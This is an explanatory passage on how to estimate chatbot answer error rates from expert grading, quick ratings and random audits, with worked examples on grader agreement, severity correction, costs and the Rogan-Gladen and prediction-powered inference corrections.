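Even trained graders make mistakes, so many organisers have two people grade each answer independently. If the two can't agree, a neutral expert decides, so that the result doesn't depend on which grader is more persistent. The graders usually score a small batch first. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark on AI advice, two raters scored the same ten answers and discussed every gap of two points or more before the main work. *Thomson* (2026) recommends filling this batch with difficult cases.

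Disagreements between graders can also show that the grading form is flawed. In the process described in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a senior expert settles each disputed item, and the organisers revise a definition if graders keep disagreeing about it. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), which tests AI investment advisers, two new people regraded 10% of the material to test whether outsiders could apply the finished guidelines. For *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians wrote the rubrics and repeatedly adjudicated them.

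Suppose two graders both have the pharmacist's rates, make their mistakes independently, and grade 100 answers, five of which are wrong. Together they will flag about 21 answers. An adjudicator who verifies all 21 will find about three of the five errors, whereas one grader alone would flag two. Both graders will miss about two errors, and probably more in practice, since two pharmacists tend to overlook the same things.

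Averaging more experts' scores reduces random differences, but slowly. Hao and colleagues report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. For accuracy it was 0.20 for a single expert and 0.55 for the average of five. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the figure for one expert and *k* is the number of experts. With *r* = 0.20, it takes 16 experts to reach 0.80. One reason for the low starting figure is that most of the answers were fairly good, which left few differences for experts to agree on. Their yes-or-no verdicts on potential harm agreed better, with a kappa of 0.58.

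Graders may also disagree because of the question put to the chatbot. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met in 77% of verdicts, so two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4. HealthBench's developers, who measured agreement differently, put it at 55% to 75%.

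Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When medical knowledge was uncertain but the information was complete, they disagreed in 13.4%. An organiser can therefore prevent some disputes by stating the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines in the question. The gain may be modest, because these categories explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

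### Correcting for severe and lenient graders

If different graders mark different answers, an answer's score depends partly on who marked it. *Leveraging feedback mechanisms to improve the quality of objective structured clinical examinations* cites a study of clinical exams in which a different group of examiners changed up to 16% of the pass or fail decisions. The many-facet Rasch model, which testing specialists use for essays and clinical exams, estimates each grader's severity and removes it:

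ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *B* − *D* − *C* − *F*ₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that the grader gives score *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one point lower. *B* is the answer's quality, *D* is how demanding the criterion is, *C* is the grader's severity and *F*ₖ is how hard it is to move up to score *k*. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together.

Suppose an average grader, with *C* = 0, is equally likely to give an answer a 4 or a 5. For a severe grader with *C* = 1, the odds of a 5 over a 4 fall to e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If she gives one of those two scores, it will be a 5 only about 27% of the time. The model adjusts for severity, so her 4 counts as evidence of a better answer than a lenient colleague's 4.

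Correcting scores for a grader's severity works only if graders share some answers or the organiser assigns answers at random. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a grader who gives low scores is severe or received worse answers. The correction also assumes that each grader is about equally severe throughout. A pharmacist who is strict about doses but never looks up references doesn't fit that assumption, and adjusting her scores can't show which references are invented.

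The correction would probably change little in a programme like HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall severity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Specific yes-or-no criteria may leave graders little room to differ in severity compared with a five-point scale. Some of the poor agreement among Hao and colleagues' experts could therefore come from differences in severity, which this model could remove.

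### What it costs per answer

Most of the expense is the time experts spend verifying answers. The figures below assume that an expert costs $100 an hour and needs 30 minutes to verify an answer. Each grader completes the practice set and the retest, 80 answers in all, which another expert has to verify beforehand.

| Step | Cost per answer, 500 live answers | Cost per answer, 50 live answers |
|---|---|---|
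| First grader | $50 | $50 |
| Second grader | $50 | $50 |
| Adjudication of one answer in five | $10 | $10 |
| Training two graders and preparing the practice answers | $24 | $240 |
| Total | $134 | $350 |

An impression rating that takes two minutes would cost about $3. Training adds little to the total cost when the graders go on to mark hundreds of answers, but for a project with 50 answers it would cost more than the grading. A small project could train its graders on ten or fifteen answers, though this would give only a rough estimate of their error rates. It could also borrow graders and practice answers from a larger programme in the same field.

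Having a second person grade only one answer in five would reduce the first total to about $86. Cutting the time per answer would save more, but graders would probably have to stop looking up sources, and the organiser would then be paying a specialist for a rating based on impression.

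## How can many quick ratings and a few expert checks give one error rate?

An organiser can have experts check a random sample of the answers, measure how far off the quick ratings are in that sample, and correct the overall error rate by that amount. The result is right on average even if the ratings are poor, but nearly all of its precision comes from the expert checks.

Combining quick ratings with a few expert checks saves money. At $50 per answer, having experts verify 10,000 answers would cost $500,000, while two-minute impression ratings at $3 each would cost $30,000. But the share of answers that reviewers flag differs from the share that are wrong, because reviewers miss errors and flag sound answers.

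### Correcting for known error rates

Some flags fall on wrong answers and some on right ones:

flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The detection rate is the hit rate, or one minus the miss rate. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

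The teaching experts who checked an LLM judge's scores caught 44% of the planted errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. If graders with those rates flag 13% of a new set of answers, the formula gives an error rate of (13 − 10) / (44 − 10), or 8.8%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 88 would be wrong, and the graders would have flagged about 39 of those, along with about 91 sound answers.

The trainee doctors flagged 26% of wrong items and 14% of correct ones. For graders like them, a flagged rate of 15% implies that 8.3% of answers are wrong, and a flagged rate of 16% implies 16.7%. One more flag per 100 answers doubles the estimate because the formula divides by the difference between 26% and 14%, which magnifies any chance variation about eightfold. With 1,000 answers, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) would be about 9 points, which makes an estimate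 of 8.3% useless.

That calculation assumes the organiser knows the graders' error rates exactly. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show how much uncertainty estimating those rates can add. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from having tested only 32 uninfected people. With two false positives instead of one, the estimate would have been negative.

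When errors are rare, an organiser therefore needs to test her graders mostly on sound answers, to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows what can happen with too few labels of one kind. The researchers corrected an LLM judge's rates for recommendations that were not in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

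The correction works well with an accurate grader. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. In a test, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others (3%), so the researchers divided by the 84-point difference between these rates instead of by 12 points. They still had to assume that the error rates from the test held for all 65,704 pairs.

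That assumption is risky for human reviewers, who may object less when errors are rare. By the earlier estimate, the trainees' detection rate might fall to 14% and their false-alarm rate to 6% in a job where few answers were wrong. If 10% of answers were wrong, they would flag 6.8% of all answers. An organiser who corrected that figure using the rates from the test would estimate an error rate of −60%.

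A judge's error rates can also differ between the chatbots it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades from one LLM judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The shared correction made the comparison less accurate than no correction because the judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

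### Correcting with a random audit

A random audit of the answers themselves removes the need to assume that error rates carry over from a test. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling: they take a cheap measurement of everything and an expensive one of a random subset. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version in which a model's predictions are the cheap measurement. For an average, it works like this:

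estimate = mean quick rating on all answers + mean of (expert verdict − quick rating) on the audited answers

A flag or a verdict of "wrong" counts as 1, and anything else as 0. Suppose that reviewers flag 4% of 10,000 answers and that experts verify 300 of them chosen at random:

| | Experts find it wrong | Experts find it right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged it | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Reviewers passed it | 26 | 262 | 288 |
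| Total | 36 | 264 | 300 |

The experts found 24 more wrong answers than the reviewers flagged, which is 8% of 300. Adding this to the overall 4% gives an estimate of 12%.

The standard error is

√(variance of the differences / 300 + variance of the quick ratings / 10,000).

The expert's verdict minus the quick rating is +1 for the 26 errors that reviewers missed, −1 for the two false alarms and 0 for the other 272 answers, so the variance of this difference is 0.087. The variance of the quick ratings is 0.038. The combined estimate therefore has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The audit alone would also have given 12% (36 / 300), with a standard error of 1.9 points.

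The two estimates match because reviewers happened to flag 4% of the audited answers, the same share as among all the answers. If the audit had included a larger share of flagged answers, the quick ratings would have lowered the estimate.

The Rogan–Gladen formula also gives 12% from the same 300 checks, but with a standard error of about 3.8 points. This fits a proof in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples.

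The advantage of Rogan and Gladen's formula is that it stays valid when the share of wrong answers changes, as long as the graders' own error rates do not (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*). An organiser could therefore use it with a practice set in which a quarter of the answers contain seeded errors. She could not use that set as the audit, because the audit has to be a random sample of the answers she wants to know about.

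### Why weak ratings add so little

Expert checks of about 360 answers, without any quick ratings, would also have given a standard error of 1.7 points. The 10,000 ratings therefore replaced only about 60 expert checks, which would have cost $3,000, a tenth of what the ratings cost. Quick ratings make financial sense only if they already exist, perhaps as user feedback, or if a model can produce them for a few cents each.

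The quick ratings add so little because most of the errors are in answers that reviewers passed. All 9,600 of those answers have the same rating, so only the experts can find out how many are wrong.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a limit on what ratings can save. If *n* expert checks would be enough on their own, then even with unlimited quick ratings an organiser still needs at least

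*n* × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the ratings and the experts' verdicts. The table applies this to graders from earlier experiments, assuming that 12% of answers are wrong:

| Graders | Errors caught | False alarms | ρ² | Fewest expert checks that could replace 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee doctors, exam answers | 26% | 14% | 0.01 | 297 |
| Teaching experts, scores for videos | 44% | 10% | 0.10 | 270 |
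| Reviewers in the example above | 28% | 0.8% | 0.20 | 240 |
| GPT-4o, medical texts | 83.5% | 13.9% | 0.30 | 211 |

Even GPT-4o would save less than a third of the expert checks, because errors are so rare that most of the answers it flagged would be sound.

Weak ratings can also make the estimate less precise. Using the trainees' ratings at full strength in the audit formula would raise the standard error from 1.9 to 2.7 points, because their many false alarms add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the ratings by a weight set from the data. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 uses the audit alone. For the reviewers in the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives almost the same standard error as a weight of 1. For the trainees, it would be close to 0.1.

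Lee and colleagues asked when ratings corrected by Rogan and Gladen's formula beat the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for this, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. By Lee and colleagues' own formula, a judge that correctly identifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones helps only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are wrong. Organisers usually hope for an error rate well below 17%.

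### Auditing the answers that everyone liked

Checking only the answers that reviewers flagged would understate the error rate. In the example, experts would check 400 answers and confirm about 330 errors. The organiser might then report that 3.3% of the answers were wrong, when the real figure was about 12%. The other 870 or so errors would be in answers that no expert had checked.

A high-certainty automatic score can mislead an organiser in the same way. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways of choosing 250 of a system's 1,000 answers for checking. It used 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, and people had already judged whether the evidence supported each answer. One method assigned fewer checks where the automatic scores indicated high certainty. For one system, it cut the checks in the highest-scoring group from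 25 to 5, although people had found only 77% of those answers properly supported. The method's mean squared error for that system was 72% higher than when checks were spread in proportion to group size.

An organiser can still check some groups more heavily, as long as she weights the results back to each group's real size. Suppose she has experts verify 100 of the 400 flagged answers and 200 of the 9,600 others, and they find 83 and 18 errors:

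| Group | Answers | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 83 (83%) | 332 |
| Passed | 9,600 | 200 | 18 (9%) | 864 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 101 | 1,196 (12.0%) |

Without weights, she would report that 101 of 300 answers (34%) were wrong. Each checked answer has to count for the number of answers it represents, which is 4 if it was flagged and 48 if it was passed.

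This design is good for learning about flagged answers, but it measures the overall rate less precisely than checking both groups in proportion to their size (a standard error of 1.9 points against 1.7). The best number of checks for a group is proportional to

group size × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of wrong answers in the group. Here the formula assigns about 15 of the 300 checks to flagged answers, close to the 12 they would get in proportion to their numbers. Extra checks improve the overall estimate most in large groups where about half the answers are wrong. But the organiser doesn't know *p* beforehand, and a wrong guess can make matters worse, as it did for Liu and colleagues' system. They recommend starting with checks in proportion to group size. Once they had divided answers into ten groups by score, even the best linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered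 inference reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5% more.

### When the experts find no errors

Suppose that experts check 60 randomly chosen answers from a highly rated group and find no errors. Some answers in the group could still be wrong, even though the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. If 5% were wrong, 60 random checks would find no errors 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). By the rule of three, after *n* random checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, with 95% confidence, which is 5% for 60 checks.

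With 60 clean checks, the limit is 5%, or up to 480 wrong answers in a group of 9,600. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean checks.

The rule applies only to checks that would have found the error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in the work of AI agents handling transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. As a rough illustration, the paper suggests that if such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate might be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

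### When the experts miss errors too

All these calculations assume the experts' verdicts are correct. If the experts in the example missed a quarter of the errors, there would be 48 errors instead of the 36 they found, and the true rate would be about 16%. The standard error would still be 1.7 points, because it measures only the chance variation in which answers were audited.

In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated this problem. When they treated the combined verdict of two fallible people as correct, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 43% to 82% of the time, depending on the scenario. Combining verdicts did not remove the bias, because both people tended to get the same difficult items wrong. Shared errors are also a problem for statistical methods that do without a trusted standard. *Debiased Inference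 for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes one that compares several imperfect graders. It requires their errors to be independent after accounting for known features of the items, which would not be the case for two pharmacists who both trust a plausible reference.

Chew and Williams propose rechecking a sample of the experts' own verdicts. Suppose a senior pharmacist thoroughly rechecks 60 of the 300 audited answers, chosen at random, and finds three errors that the first experts had passed. Three in 60 is 5%, so the estimate rises from 12% to 17%. The standard error nearly doubles, to about 3.3 points, because the correction is based on only 60 answers. The pharmacist can recheck disputed answers more often than the rest, but must include some on which the first experts agreed, to find errors they all missed. The organiser must also record each answer's chance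 of selection to calculate the weights. Any errors the senior pharmacist consistently misses will still bias the result.

### What to report

A reader can judge an error rate only if the report states who graded the answers, what they checked, how long they had, and how often they miss errors and raise false alarms. The report should also define a wrong answer and explain how the organiser chose the answers for expert checking. Fiedler recommends stating whether a rate is raw or corrected, and which sources of uncertainty its confidence interval covers. A report that compares two chatbots should give the graders' error rates separately for each chatbot.

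For the example in this section, with an invented test of the experts added, the statement might read:

Reviewers with pharmacy training spent about two minutes on each of 10,000 answers, without looking anything up, and flagged 4% as wrong. Two pharmacists then split a random sample of 300 of the 10,000 answers, spending about 30 minutes on each and opening a source for every claim. We counted an answer as wrong if it contained any false claim or invented reference. The pharmacists found 36 wrong answers. The reviewers missed 26 of these (72%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 264 (0.8%). We estimate that 12% of the 10,000 answers are wrong (95% confidence interval 8.6% to 15.4%). The interval does not account for errors the pharmacists missed. In a separate test, they missed 6 of 40 deliberately planted errors (15%). If they missed the same share here, the true rate is about 14%.
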